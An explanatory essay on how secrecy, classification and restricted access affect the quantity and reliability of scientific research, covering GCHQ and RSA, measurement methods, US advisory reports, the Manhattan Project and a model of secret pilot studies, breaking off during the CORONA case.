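# How Secrecy and Restricted Access Affect the Output and Quality of Scientific Research

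## Kinds of restriction and how their effects are measured

Scientists normally publish their findings so that others can check and build on them. Governments, companies and scientists themselves sometimes prevent this by keeping results secret or limiting who may read them, work on the subject or handle the materials. Historians and economists have tried to establish how these restrictions affect the amount and reliability of research. Public-key cryptography is a useful first case because two groups reached the same result about four years apart and only one published it.

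In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, found a practical way to do this in 1973, within six weeks of starting the job. The private key is a pair of large prime numbers, and the public key is their product, which is easy to compute but very hard to factor. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, GCHQ told its intelligence allies about the method, decided it was too demanding for the computers of the day, and left it unused. The public learned of it 24 years after Cocks found it.

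Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT independently found the method, now called RSA after their initials, in 1977 and mailed out 4,000 copies of their report. Rivest's *The Early Days of RSA* lists what followed: rival schemes from 1978 onward, a long series of attacks, a special chip that cut decryption from about 30 seconds to 0.4, and a public challenge to break a 129-digit key. A team using thousands of computers on the internet broke the key in 1994, and the result helped users decide how long a safe key had to be. Rivest concludes that confidence in a cipher comes from "intensive public review", which GCHQ's version could not get.

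Secrecy does not seem to explain the whole difference. Cocks thinks GCHQ was right in 1973 about how much computing the method required, and RSA itself stayed slow until computers improved. Secrecy also delayed public knowledge of the method by only about four years, because researchers outside GCHQ discovered it independently. Another GCHQ result was discovered twice. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history from the US National Security Agency, describes a top-secret GCHQ paper of 1974 that contained the key-exchange method Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976.

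### What a restriction limits, and who imposes it

The most familiar restrictions limit publishing. A government can classify information, which means legally marking it as secret so that only approved people may see it. Its patent office can also issue a secrecy order, which forbids a private inventor to disclose an invention and suspends the patent application. Under the US rules set out in the Federal Register (2025), the patent commissioner must issue one whenever the head of an interested agency judges that publication would harm national security. Companies can choose to protect trade secrets without an order. A journal can reject a paper or ask its authors to remove the details of a dangerous method.

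Scientists also restrict access to their own work. Early in 1940 a few American physicists began to hold back papers on nuclear fission for fear of helping Germany build a bomb, though they still circulated the results to American colleagues. Quist describes this in *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook for US officials who classify nuclear information, and adds that researchers also keep quiet for a more ordinary reason, to avoid being beaten to publication. *For Money or Glory?*, a study of mathematicians, physicists and experimental biologists, found that fear of being beaten to a result was the factor most closely related to their secrecy. Industry funding was associated with more secrecy, and collaboration with industry was associated with less.

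Other restrictions limit what a scientist may read. Compartmentalization, the usual form in secret projects, gives people only the information their own task requires. Two researchers in neighboring groups may hold the same security clearance and still not be allowed to discuss a problem with each other. Scientists can also lose access to research without any rule about secrecy. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) describes how the First World War delayed deliveries of foreign journals, and how Allied scientists then organized a boycott of their German and Austrian colleagues that outlasted the war.

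Limits on materials and tools can leave the published literature open to everyone while restricting the means of repeating an experiment. This is generally called controlled access, where approved people may use data, materials or tools that others may not. US law controls access to certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, called "select agents", in this way. An AI company does something similar when it lets customers query a model but doesn't release the model weights, the learned numbers that make it run.

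Finally, a government can limit who takes part in research through clearances, visas and conditions on grants. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, points out that governments' most direct instruments act on money and people, so any effect on papers is indirect and delayed. National security is only one reason for restrictions. Jasanoff (2006) adds the privacy of research subjects and the confidentiality of business information, and argues that the right degree of openness depends on the context.

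### How a restriction could change the science

Restrictions harm research most simply by keeping scientists from results they could use, often from a different field where nobody thought to look. Conversation matters as much as print in spreading these results. Quist cites research on laboratories in which one well-connected person, a "technological gatekeeper", picks up news from outside and passes it to colleagues. That research found no gatekeepers in classified work, where information travelled mostly in written reports.

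People also repeat work when they don't know it has been done, which takes time they could have spent on a new problem. An official who classifies a result may want an adversary's scientists to lose that time. But repetition has some value in confirming results. In the spring of 1939, groups in the United States, France and the Soviet Union each measured how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. Their figures ranged from two to four, but all three supported the conclusion that a chain reaction was possible, which made that conclusion much more credible.

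Secrecy also reduces the number of critics. A classified report goes to a few readers, perhaps none of them expert in its exact subject, and sometimes the only experts are the people working on the project. Quist gives the example of the British navy, which compared gun-control systems in secret in 1912 and 1913 and chose an inferior one. This mistake badly hurt the navy at the Battle of Jutland.

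Restrictions can weaken the rewards of research, because scientists build careers on credit for publishing first. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured part of that reward by following teams that lost a race to determine the structure of a protein. The losers received less attention than the winners, but they were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. Coming second therefore reduces the reward much less than never being able to publish. The prospect of not publishing may also discourage people from applying for restricted jobs. The US Atomic Energy Commission said in 1949 that this was hampering its hiring, and a Defense Department report of 1970 described growing trouble in recruiting "the most brilliant and capable minds" for highly classified laboratories. Both statements are employers' accounts of their own difficulties, and neither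 includes a count of the people who were deterred.

Secrecy could improve research by removing the pressure to publish first. Hill and Stein (2025) studied that pressure in *Race to the Bottom*, using the Protein Data Bank, a public store of protein structures. Teams finished structures at the 90th percentile of expected promise more than two months sooner than those at the 10th, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The promising proteins might just have been harder, so Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to cover many structures and who cared less about publishing first. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker among those groups, which suggests that racing to publish was a cause.

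Scientists racing to publish first already hide their progress from one another, and they hurry partly because they don't know how close their rivals are. Secrecy should therefore slow the race only where publication is no longer the prize. Cocks describes something like this at GCHQ, where people would share half-finished ideas that an academic would keep back, because they wanted the solution and did not much care who found it.

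### Measuring output and quality

Because these routes do not all affect research in the same direction, researchers need to measure the overall result. They usually count published papers, which is easy but doesn't measure the papers' quality. The count can also miss work that is publicly available but never described in a journal. Only about 20 percent of the structures that the less competitive groups deposited in the Protein Data Bank ever appeared in a journal article, compared with more than 80 percent of those from other groups.

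Shares of papers can also suggest a retreat from foreign partners when the number of joint papers is growing. Wagner reports that papers written only by authors in China rose from 77 to about 82 percent of the country's output between 2018 and 2025. Wagner's totals imply that papers with foreign co-authors also grew over those years, from about 140,000 to 230,000, but more slowly than purely domestic papers.

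Citations come closer to measuring follow-on research, the later work that builds on an earlier result. Hill and Stein object to using them to measure quality, because papers on important topics or by famous authors attract citations regardless of how well the research was done. Scientists may also refuse to cite people they dislike. During the First World War, a missing reference to a German paper could mean either ignorance or hostility. To distinguish the two, Iaria and colleagues looked at citations to foreign papers from before 1914, which everyone had been able to read. Those citations did not fall disproportionately, so ignorance of the newer work is the better explanation.

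Patents show whether an idea reached technology, but they are unreliable evidence of where the idea came from. A 1972 US patent for monitoring brain waves cites no scientific papers, not even those of Hans Berger, who laid the foundations of the field. Iaria and colleagues therefore traced words instead of citations. They collected every word that first appeared in the title of a scientific paper between 1905 and 1930, such as "isotope", "hormone" and "magnetron", and searched for those words in the text of more than 2.5 million patents. They found "magnetron" 9,638 times and "electroencephalogram" seven times.

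A new word is a reasonable sign of a new concept, but plenty of good work needs no new words, and authors can change their words without changing their research. In a preliminary sample of computer science papers, Wagner found that the word "jamming" became about half as common in work from China after 2018, while its use worldwide rose almost fivefold. The data are not enough to tell whether authors in China dropped the subject or only the word.

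The most direct evidence of reliability is the number of errors that people find later, through corrections, retractions and failed attempts to repeat an experiment. But this count can make secret work look more reliable than it is, because secret work has few readers and a clean record may only mean that nobody checked. An objective score avoids this bias, but most fields have nothing comparable to the one for protein structures, called refinement resolution. It measures how fine a detail the experimental data can show, and the researcher cannot manipulate it.

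### Comparing restricted and unrestricted research

Suppose a government restricts a field and its output falls from 100 papers a year to 70. The restriction may not have caused the whole loss, since a war or a budget cut might have reduced output anyway. Researchers therefore look for a comparison group of similar scientists, patents or fields that were not restricted. In the invented figures below, an unrestricted field lost 10 papers over the same years.

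| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted field | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Unrestricted field | 100 | 90 | −10 |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, −30 − (−10) = −20 papers a year. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) describes it as the most widely used design for finding causes in non-experimental data.

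This comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the restriction, the average outcomes of the two groups would have followed parallel paths (*CausalReasoningBenchmark*, 2026). Here, the restricted field would also have lost 10 papers and ended at 90. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction, so researchers usually check whether output in the two fields changed in parallel beforehand. This helps, but something else could still have affected only one field at the same time as the restriction.

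The assumption also depends on the unit of measurement, as *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) explains. The choice of unit makes no difference in the table because both fields start at 100. If the restricted field had instead fallen from 200 to 140, a researcher who expected it to lose 10 papers, as its neighbour did, would estimate the effect at −50 papers, while one who expected it to lose 10 percent would estimate −40.

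The effect is also harder to measure when the restriction changes the comparison group. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that American firms under secrecy orders in the Second World War moved their patenting into other areas of technology. If 5 of the unrestricted field's 90 papers came from scientists who had left the restricted field, the unrestricted field would have dropped to 85 without them, and the true effect would be −15.

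Good comparison groups are hard to find. In one comparison, Iaria and colleagues used American biochemists, who had relied on leading research from the enemy side, and American biologists, who had relied more on leading research from home. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, so the war's general disruption should largely cancel out. They then repeated the analysis without chemists, who were most heavily involved in weapons work, and used more than 6,500 obituaries to check that the scientists who depended on foreign research had not died at a higher rate.

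### Hidden research and lost research

Even with a perfect comparison group, a count of papers cannot distinguish research that nobody did from research that was kept secret, because secret work leaves no public record. The estimate of −20 would be the same whether the restricted scientists wrote 20 classified reports of the same standard that year, and so produced as much as before, or wrote none. The immediate loss to outsiders would also be the same, since they would have 20 fewer results to build on. A count of British publications on public-key cryptography in 1973 would have missed Cocks's classified work.

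The amount of hidden material is large but poorly known. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 US secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024, including 356 new ones, up from 125 the year before. An invention may stay out of patent statistics even after its order is lifted. When the Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported on inventions released that year, the patent office had no record that any of them had since received a patent. Galison, in *Removing Knowledge*, estimates that the Library of Congress holds about 7.5 billion pages and thinks the number of classified pages is very probably much larger. Much of the classified material is not science, and page counts are a poor measure of how many discoveries it contains.

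Published records can also make the damage look too small. Wagner notes that the data don't show which collaborations were prevented by fear or paperwork, or which students chose another field. Opening the archives can't fill these gaps, though it can reveal work that people did in secret, as it did for GCHQ's cryptography in 1997 and for most of America's wartime secret patents, which the government released together in November 1945.

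## The case that openness makes science faster and more reliable

Scientists have long argued that secrecy slows research and lets mistakes survive because it keeps people from reading and criticizing one another's work. After 1945, advisers to the American government also argued that a country that publishes its research grows stronger than its rivals, even though the rivals can read it too. For that to be true, publishing must help the country more than it helps its rivals. If publishing sped up American work by three months and Soviet work by five, science would advance faster, but the United States would lose two months of its lead.

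### Credit in exchange for disclosure

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942) set out four rules that scientists feel bound by. One was "communism", meaning common ownership. Under this rule, a discovery belongs to everyone because it grew out of other people's work, and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Scientists earn that recognition by publishing, so Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". His example of someone who broke the rule is Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. People admired Cavendish's talent, but Aldous Huxley found such a man "selfish and anti-social".

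Merton also thought openness kept scientists honest. Fraud in science seemed very rare to him, though he saw no good evidence that scientists were more honest than anyone else. He credited the "rigorous policing" that comes from other experts being able to check their results. If he was right, a secret project staffed by the same people would lose some of its protection against false claims. But Merton inferred his rules from what scientists wrote and condemned, and did not measure fraud or output. *Merton's 'Norms' in Political and Intellectual Context* (2007) describes the essay as a response to the intense politics surrounding science then, which is a reason not to read it as a neutral survey of how scientists behaved.

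The economists Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, treated the same custom as a way of paying for research. They argued that science differs from technology more in how urgently people disclose their findings than in how abstract the work is or who funds it. Any number of people can use a piece of knowledge without using it up, but an owner who wants to sell it has to keep it from people who haven't paid, including some who would have made good use of it.

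Science rewards researchers with reputation. Credit goes to the first person to announce a result, so a scientist who holds one back gets no credit for it and may lose that credit to a rival. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) call this the "rule of priority" and describe it as an incentive to disclose. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, adds that rapid disclosure lets other scientists quickly discard an unreliable finding, or confirm it and combine it with what they already know. In practice the rule is less strict than in theory, since the scooped teams Hill and Stein studied still received some credit.

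Reputation doesn't pay for equipment, and Dasgupta and David concluded that open science needs continuing public subsidies. Hill and Stein's study of protein structures also suggests that the reward that persuades scientists to publish can make some of their published work less reliable. Theory alone is not enough to determine whether the gains outweigh the losses.

### Advice to the US government, 1945 to 1982

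Vannevar Bush, who ran America's wartime research office, argued in 1945 that the country's defense would depend on new scientific advances, and that these would come faster if it released what it already knew. Quist quotes him along with the Tolman Committee, which met the same year to recommend how much of the Manhattan Project's science to declassify. The committee thought there were probably good reasons to keep much of the science secret if war was likely within five or ten years. But it thought the same secrecy would "weaken us disastrously" in perhaps twenty years, because over that time the greatest strength would come from completely open science. The committee based these periods on judgment and did not estimate how much faster open research would go.

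The physicists Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner warned in 1955 that the United States would find it very hard to stay ahead if the Soviets learned everything the Americans knew and the Americans learned nothing in return. Their warning followed a meeting in Geneva where American and Soviet scientists discussed peaceful uses of atomic energy.

Fifteen years later Seitz led a review that was much more critical of secrecy, and he reported that the classification system needed "major surgery" (Defense Science Board, 1970). The Board, which advises the Pentagon, gave him a task force of nine people with long experience of military research, including Edward Teller, a principal designer of the hydrogen bomb, and William McLean, who had led the development of the Sidewinder missile. The task force also consulted Admiral Hyman Rickover, the Navy's director of nuclear power, and Michael May, the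 head of the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons.

The task force estimated that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and advised the Pentagon not to count on more than one year for anything vital. It called the five-year figure a guess and did not list secrets with the dates other countries learned them. It also thought classification is sometimes better at keeping information from friends than from enemies. A determined spy service can get around the rules, while American scientists without the right clearance obey them. If so, secrecy could slow the country's own research more than its rival's.

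The task force therefore proposed cutting the volume of classified scientific and technical information by "perhaps as much as 90 percent". Officials would classify less and release what they did classify sooner, usually within one to five years, when much Top Secret technical material at the time took twelve. They could then guard the small amount that remained secret more strictly.

Under the proposal, research and early development would be open, and secrecy would mainly cover detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques, which companies also hide from competitors. The Pentagon already left nearly all its basic research unclassified, so the proposal mattered most for the next stage, when engineers explore whether an idea could become a weapon. The task force also criticized "special access" rules, which admit only selected people to a program, because they leave fewer capable people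 to work on a hard problem. It examined one such program, Eighth Card, and concluded that the program should never have had these rules.

The task force gave three examples to show that openness speeds up technology. The American lead in microwave electronics and computers grew greatly after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research. Work on civilian nuclear reactors accelerated after the government declassified the field in the mid-1950s. The task force also doubted that transistors would have developed so successfully without essentially open research.

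The task force gave no figures for any of these examples, and none has a comparison group. Electronics and computing might have grown quickly after the war anyway. Congress first allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors in 1954, so new money and new information reached the industry at about the same time. Transistor research was open for most of its history, which leaves no secret period to compare it with. The task force also didn't list any fields that stagnated after declassification or any secret fields that advanced quickly.

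Some members wanted to go further, because they thought the United States would gain more than it lost from complete openness, even if no other country followed. In the summary this is the view of the whole task force, but in the main text only some members hold it. The task force's reason for not proposing complete openness was mainly political. It thought "deeply ingrained attitudes" toward secrecy would make such a radical change unacceptable. It also expected some things to stay secret, including war plans, intelligence sources and unrepaired weaknesses in weapons. For lack of time and staff, its members closely examined only a few cases of how officials classified information.

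By 1982, officials in the Reagan administration were alarmed at how much American technology the Soviet Union was acquiring, and some wanted tighter controls on scientists. A 19-member panel led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, responded with the National Academies' report *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Shortly before the report appeared, the Pentagon had about 150 of 626 papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego, warning many of the speakers only days before their talks.

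The panel agreed that the Soviets were obtaining a great deal and that some of it had damaged American security. But it saw no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused any of the serious losses it examined. More of the damage came from equipment sales, espionage and transfers through other countries. The panel also noted that papers rarely convey "know-how", the practical skill of making something work, which people usually learn by working for a long time alongside those who have it.

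From this the panel concluded that "security by accomplishment" was a better strategy than security by secrecy, for the usual reasons that openness brings better criticism and more ideas. New findings would inevitably reach the Soviet Union, so the strategy depended on American companies and armed forces using them faster, which the panel believed they could do. It mentioned an opposing argument, that the Soviets redesigned their weapons more often and so had more chances to add new technology, but said it had not been able to explore it. Seitz and Wigner's worry from 1955 was therefore not fully answered.

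The panel did accept limits on some university research, but only where a technology met all of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Acquiring it would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage.
- The United States is the only source, or any other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

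Research on monoclonal antibodies, which are identical antibodies made in a laboratory, was moving fast but had no apparent military use, so the panel would not have restricted it. Aerodynamic design had obvious military uses but changed too slowly to qualify for restrictions. The panel's main example of a borderline field was part of microelectronics. In that field, the panel would have let the government exclude citizens of certain countries from projects it funded and take 60 days to suggest changes to a paper. The government could not have required those changes.

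Cryptography already had a mild review of this kind. Corson's *What price security?* reported that researchers had voluntarily sent about 50 papers to the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, which suggested changes to only a couple. Some researchers refused to take part. The panel doubted that the system would work in larger fields, where researchers don't all know one another.

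The panel studied leaks much more closely than the benefits of openness. Intelligence officials gave it secret briefings, and the RAND Corporation analyzed what the Soviets had obtained. In its main argument, the panel supported the claim that openness speeds up science with its members' own judgment and one detailed historical example, the transistor, which the 1970 task force had already used.

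Many of these advisers also stood to gain from fewer controls. Corson's panel included six current or former university presidents, whose institutions would have had to follow any new rules, and scientific societies paid for part of the study. But the Defense Department also helped pay for it, and the members, who included a former NSA director, reached their conclusions unanimously. The weapons scientists of 1970 had a different interest, because their laboratories were struggling to recruit. Their experience makes their testimony valuable, but they could not know from it what the same program would have achieved in the open.

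### Openness as a strategic strength

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who had helped to stop missile warheads from burning up on re-entry, made the most ambitious version of the argument. In *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz (1989) claimed that in a long peacetime rivalry a country gains more from its own openness than its adversaries do. The title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who had urged Roosevelt and Churchill, without success, to be more open about nuclear weapons.

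Kantrowitz started from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by trying out ideas and eliminating errors, and he thought secrecy interfered with both. A person with a strange new idea usually has to win support outside an organization before its leaders will listen, which is much harder when the project is secret. Secrecy also protects "cherished errors", his term for mistakes that powerful people want to keep for the sake of their reputations, politics or money. Critics can attack such an error at meetings and in journals when the science is open, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight that the more powerful side wins. Kantrowitz expected secrecy to do the most harm in ambitious projects, since engineers can plan a small improvement but a large advance brings errors that nobody can foresee.

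Kantrowitz argued that secret research succeeded in the Second World War because the new wartime organizations recruited people who were not used to abusing secrecy. He thought secrecy could work well for a short time, but that over the years people learn to use it to hide failures, win fights with other agencies and advance their careers. He was convinced that the war would have gone quite differently if America had entered it with an old and well-developed secrecy system.

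Kantrowitz accepted some military secrets, such as the positions of submarines and the designs of decoy warheads, but he wanted the government to fund small, separate public research programs alongside the secret ones. His model was cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, had objected that public research might show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz replied that Inman was admitting that a few mathematicians working in public could find what a foreign government's best secret effort would miss, in which case the NSA could miss things too. The history of public-key cryptography supports only part of this argument. GCHQ found the main ideas first, in secret, but its work did not get the public testing that RSA received.

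Kantrowitz's broader evidence for openness was the industrial revolution, when technology developed fastest in western Europe and America, the most open societies of the time. Other advocates cite the Cold War. The American Physical Society's *Balancing National Security Concerns with Scientific Openness* asks why the Soviet Union never came close to American defense technology despite its spying, secrecy and heavy spending, and MIT's *Openness and Security* cites the collapse of Soviet science as a warning against isolation. But these countries differed in wealth, markets and government as well as in openness, and the American Physical Society names America's very large investment in science as a principal reason for its lead.

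Quist cites a US panel that found Soviet institutes were isolated from one another. The panel blamed this isolation for duplicated work, the slow spread of new ideas and errors that reviewers should have caught. The theory predicts these effects, but they don't show how much of the Soviet Union's lag came from secrecy.

Kantrowitz acknowledged that researchers, himself included, start with a strong bias toward openness because publication is the route to all their rewards. He wrote that officials with access to secrets have the opposite bias, since that access gives them status and power. He had reached his own conclusion before studying the history of secrecy. In an interview for Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, he said he still wanted to study that history "so I could better make the case for openness".

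*Thoughts on the Weapon of Openness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds Kantrowitz's essay persuasive in outline but complains that it has few concrete examples and even fewer sources. It also asks why private companies, which routinely develop products in secret, don't fail in the way that secret government projects supposedly do. Kantrowitz's essay partly answers this. He was concerned with work that escapes both public scrutiny and the market, and a company with a bad product eventually loses customers. Companies also tend to hide designs and production methods, which the 1970 task force agreed were worth hiding.

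A commenter whom others call Greg challenged the claim that secrecy does more damage the longer it lasts. He argued that the NSA and most defense contractors had done secret work for decades, and that a quick comparison of their records in the 1950s and 1980s did not suggest they had become dramatically worse. If the damage stayed constant, a government could reasonably accept it as long as the benefits were larger, but damage that kept growing would eventually outweigh them. Greg admitted that larger budgets might have hidden a decline, but argued that it was up to the critics of secrecy to show one.

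The post's author replied that the Manhattan Project was too short to count against Kantrowitz, and that a real counterexample would be a major success by an institution that had worked in secret for decades. GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography seems to be one, since the agency and its predecessor had worked in secret for more than fifty years when Cocks arrived in 1973.

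## The case that closed research can match or beat open research

People who defend closed research usually begin with the Manhattan Project, a much larger success than GCHQ's. This secret American program built the first atomic bombs. Goldberg (1995) notes in *Groves and the Scientists* that the scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, designed and made the bombs almost from scratch in less than three years. If secrecy always crippled difficult research, they should have taken far longer or failed.

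Some researchers go further and argue that secrecy can improve research. It may let scientists test ideas that a cautious manager would reject and stop a field from settling too early on a wrong answer.

### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, compartmentalized it heavily. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, and only he knew the entire project. In his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information* (2025), Groves wrote that he wanted nothing in print that might even attract attention to the work. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he also expected the scientists to spend all their time on the bomb and ignore interesting questions that had no direct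 use.

The scientists, who were used to talking freely, rebelled. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted on a weekly colloquium, where group leaders usually explained what they were working on and where they were stuck. A veteran in the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork* recalled that an important idea very often came from someone unconnected to the group.

The physicist Richard Feynman saw the same thing before he reached Los Alamos. As a graduate student, he visited the project's groups in Chicago to learn about their problems. He suggested a different method to one group, and a scientist there solved in half an hour a problem that had taken three months. *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman's account, also describes what happened where people could not talk to one another.

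His main example is Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project separated uranium-235, the explosive form, from the much more common uranium-238. Los Alamos sent instructions for measuring the uranium-235 in a sample, but the Oak Ridge staff kept getting it wrong. The army wanted to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, so it at first refused to let the physicist Emilio Segrè go and help. When Segrè got there, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution, and they told him they would handle the purified material the same way.

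The army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much. It didn't know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective at splitting uranium. In water, less than a tenth as much uranium can start a chain reaction that kills the people nearby. Feynman inspected the plant and found large stores of uranium on both sides of a wall. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman answered that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them, and the colonel let him explain.

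Feynman took charge of a group at Los Alamos that did calculations on business machines, and got permission to tell its members what the numbers were for. According to Shortform's *Richard Feynman, The Manhattan Project, and a New World*, their output rose tenfold, and they found ways to run several problems at once. The group also had a new leader, so knowing the purpose of their work may not account for the whole increase.

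Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by about eighteen months. Szilard was not neutral, and the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* from 1965 covers the general's troubles with him. Nobody can check his figure, because nobody ran the same project without compartmentalization. Feynman's stories are more specific, but he told them long afterward and partly to entertain.

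It is also hard to find anything that secrecy added to the research, though it had an obvious military purpose, since Germany might have used whatever it learned. The project also had a huge budget, wartime urgency and an extraordinary concentration of talent. Feynman's colleagues at Princeton stopped their own research and combined their equipment to build new apparatus for the project. Goldberg adds that the scientists' work was only one of many critical components. Germany's wartime nuclear program was secret too, and it never came close to a bomb.

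The project also drew on open science. Physicists had published the discovery of fission and the first neutron measurements in 1939, before some of them began withholding papers in 1940. Feynman describes the work at Los Alamos as mostly engineering. The project is therefore better evidence that a government can develop a weapon in secret than that it can make basic discoveries that way. Seitz's 1970 task force pointed out that most of the top scientists were inside the wartime project, which few later secret programs could match.

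Groves's rules also became more flexible in practice. In *Adaptive Secrecy in the Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Borpujari found that the project changed what it shared and hid as the needs of research and security changed. In an earlier paper, Borpujari (2021) used the term "open secrecy" for deliberately telling people something related to a secret without revealing all of it. Feynman's briefing at Oak Ridge is a good example.

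GCHQ went through a similar change. Its wartime predecessor at Bletchley Park was strictly compartmentalized, but after the war GCHQ relied on vetting its staff and kept far fewer compartments, according to the intelligence history blog siginthistorian (2022). Staff still could not demand to see another office's reports, but the looser rules fit Cocks's memory of colleagues who readily shared half-finished ideas. Los Alamos and GCHQ suggest that secret research can do well when enough capable people can talk freely within the organization, which supports limiting compartmentalization as much as it supports secrecy.

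### How hiding a pilot study can save a good idea

In *Secret Innovation* (2024), the political scientists Joseph and Poznansky argued that some radical inventions exist because of secrecy. They focused on internal secrecy, where people hide work from colleagues and superiors in their own government. Security agencies tolerate this because every extra person who knows a secret might be a spy or a leaker.

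Their model has two people, a researcher and a manager. The researcher has an idea that could be very good or very bad, and a pilot study would help show which. Running the pilot causes political damage, such as a scandal over wasted money or mistreated test subjects, and so does deploying the finished product. Whoever authorizes a step bears the full damage from it, and the other person bears only a fraction, because the public partly forgives officials who did not make the decision.

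In an open agency, the manager has to authorize the pilot and pay its full cost, then pay the full cost of deployment if the results are good. In a secret agency, the researcher can run the pilot without the manager's knowledge and pay its full cost herself, so that the manager will pay for deployment. If the pilot goes well, she takes the results to the manager, who then authorizes deployment.

The model uses these quantities:

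- λ is the probability that the pilot's results will be good enough for the manager to deploy the product.
- e₀ is the expected value of the idea before the pilot, and e₁ is its expected value if the results are that good.
- θ is the amount by which the pilot improves the product.
- k is the full political cost of the pilot, and c is the full political cost of deployment.
- x is the fraction, between 0 and 1, that the other person pays.

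The costs can differ between the two people, but the main result holds even if they are the same. In that case, secrecy rescues an idea that an open agency would reject when all of these are true:

- The manager would not deploy the idea untested: e₀ < c.
- The manager would not authorize the pilot: λ(e₁ + θ − c) < k.
- The researcher would run the pilot in secret: λ(e₁ + θ − xc) > k.

Joseph and Poznansky print the condition about untested ideas as e₀ < k, but they define c as the cost of deployment, which suggests the condition should be e₀ < c. The example below satisfies both versions.

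Suppose an idea has a 20 percent chance of being worth 100 and an 80 percent chance of being worth −20. Its expected value before the pilot is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 20 = 4. The pilot shows which value is correct but does not improve the product, so λ = 0.2, e₁ = 100 and θ = 0. Suppose also that the pilot costs 15, deployment costs 40 and x is one quarter.

The manager would not deploy the idea untested, because the expected return of 4 is less than the deployment cost of 40. The pilot is worth an expected 0.2 × (100 − 40) = 12 to the manager, which is less than its cost of 15. The researcher pays only a quarter of the deployment cost, so the pilot is worth 0.2 × (100 − 10) = 18 to her, and she is willing to pay the 15. The table shows each person's expected payoff after all costs.

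| | Manager | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 0 | 0 |
| Manager authorizes the pilot | −3 | +14.25 |
| Researcher runs the pilot in secret | +8.25 | +3 |

The researcher would prefer to have permission, but the manager would refuse it. Both gain if the researcher goes ahead without asking, even though they value the idea equally and face the same costs.

The manager would not look into the matter even if looking were free. If he found the pilot, he would have to either authorize it, for an expected loss of 3, or stop it and get nothing, so he does better by staying ignorant. Joseph and Poznansky call this "don't ask, don't tell", and it holds even when the manager does not know exactly how controversial the pilot is. In the example, he can work out that any secret pilot must cost between 12 and 18, because the researcher would have asked permission if the cost were lower and dropped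 the idea if it were higher.

The manager also has to trust the results. If the pilot shows the product to be worth 25, the manager would reject it because he would lose 40 by deploying it. The researcher would lose only 10, so she would be tempted to exaggerate the product's value. Their interests match only if she cares so much more than he does about a bad deployment that her quarter share of the loss also comes to 40. But then the secret pilot is worth only 12 to her, and she will run it only if its controversy bothers her less than it bothers him. Joseph and Poznansky call such researchers "unscrupulous patriots".

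The model predicts that secret pilots will fail more often than open ones because their ideas look less promising at the start. It also predicts that their successes will tend to be more radical, because only a very strong result persuades a skeptical manager. Joseph and Poznansky cite satellites and lithium-iodine batteries as successes, and psychic spying and cats carrying listening devices as failures.

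These examples fit, but Joseph and Poznansky did not count how many secret and open projects failed or assess how important the successes were. Connelly's *How US Intelligence Agencies Hid Their Most Shameful Experiments* quotes a research manager at an American weapons laboratory who had the opposite impression of the overall record and saw "far more progress" in unclassified fields.

### CORONA and MKULTRA

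Joseph and Poznansky tested their argument on two CIA projects from the early Cold War. CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, was their example of an idea so new that nobody could judge it in advance. The project began in the Air Force as Weapons System 117L, which was classified but not hidden from superiors. Congress received the details and approved them, and Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force, barred anyone from building even a mock-up without his permission.

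Quarles refused to start a serious development program because no country had yet put a satellite into orbit, President Eisenhower was promoting the peaceful use of space, and the administration wanted to cut military spending that was not critical. Colonel Frederic Oder, who worked on the project, then came up with a plan called Second Story. The Air Force would announce that it had canceled the satellite and was building a scientific one instead, while the CIA secretly restarted the original. The CIA's director could spend money without saying what it was for. Eisenhower apparently approved CORONA in a handwritten note on the back of an envelope.

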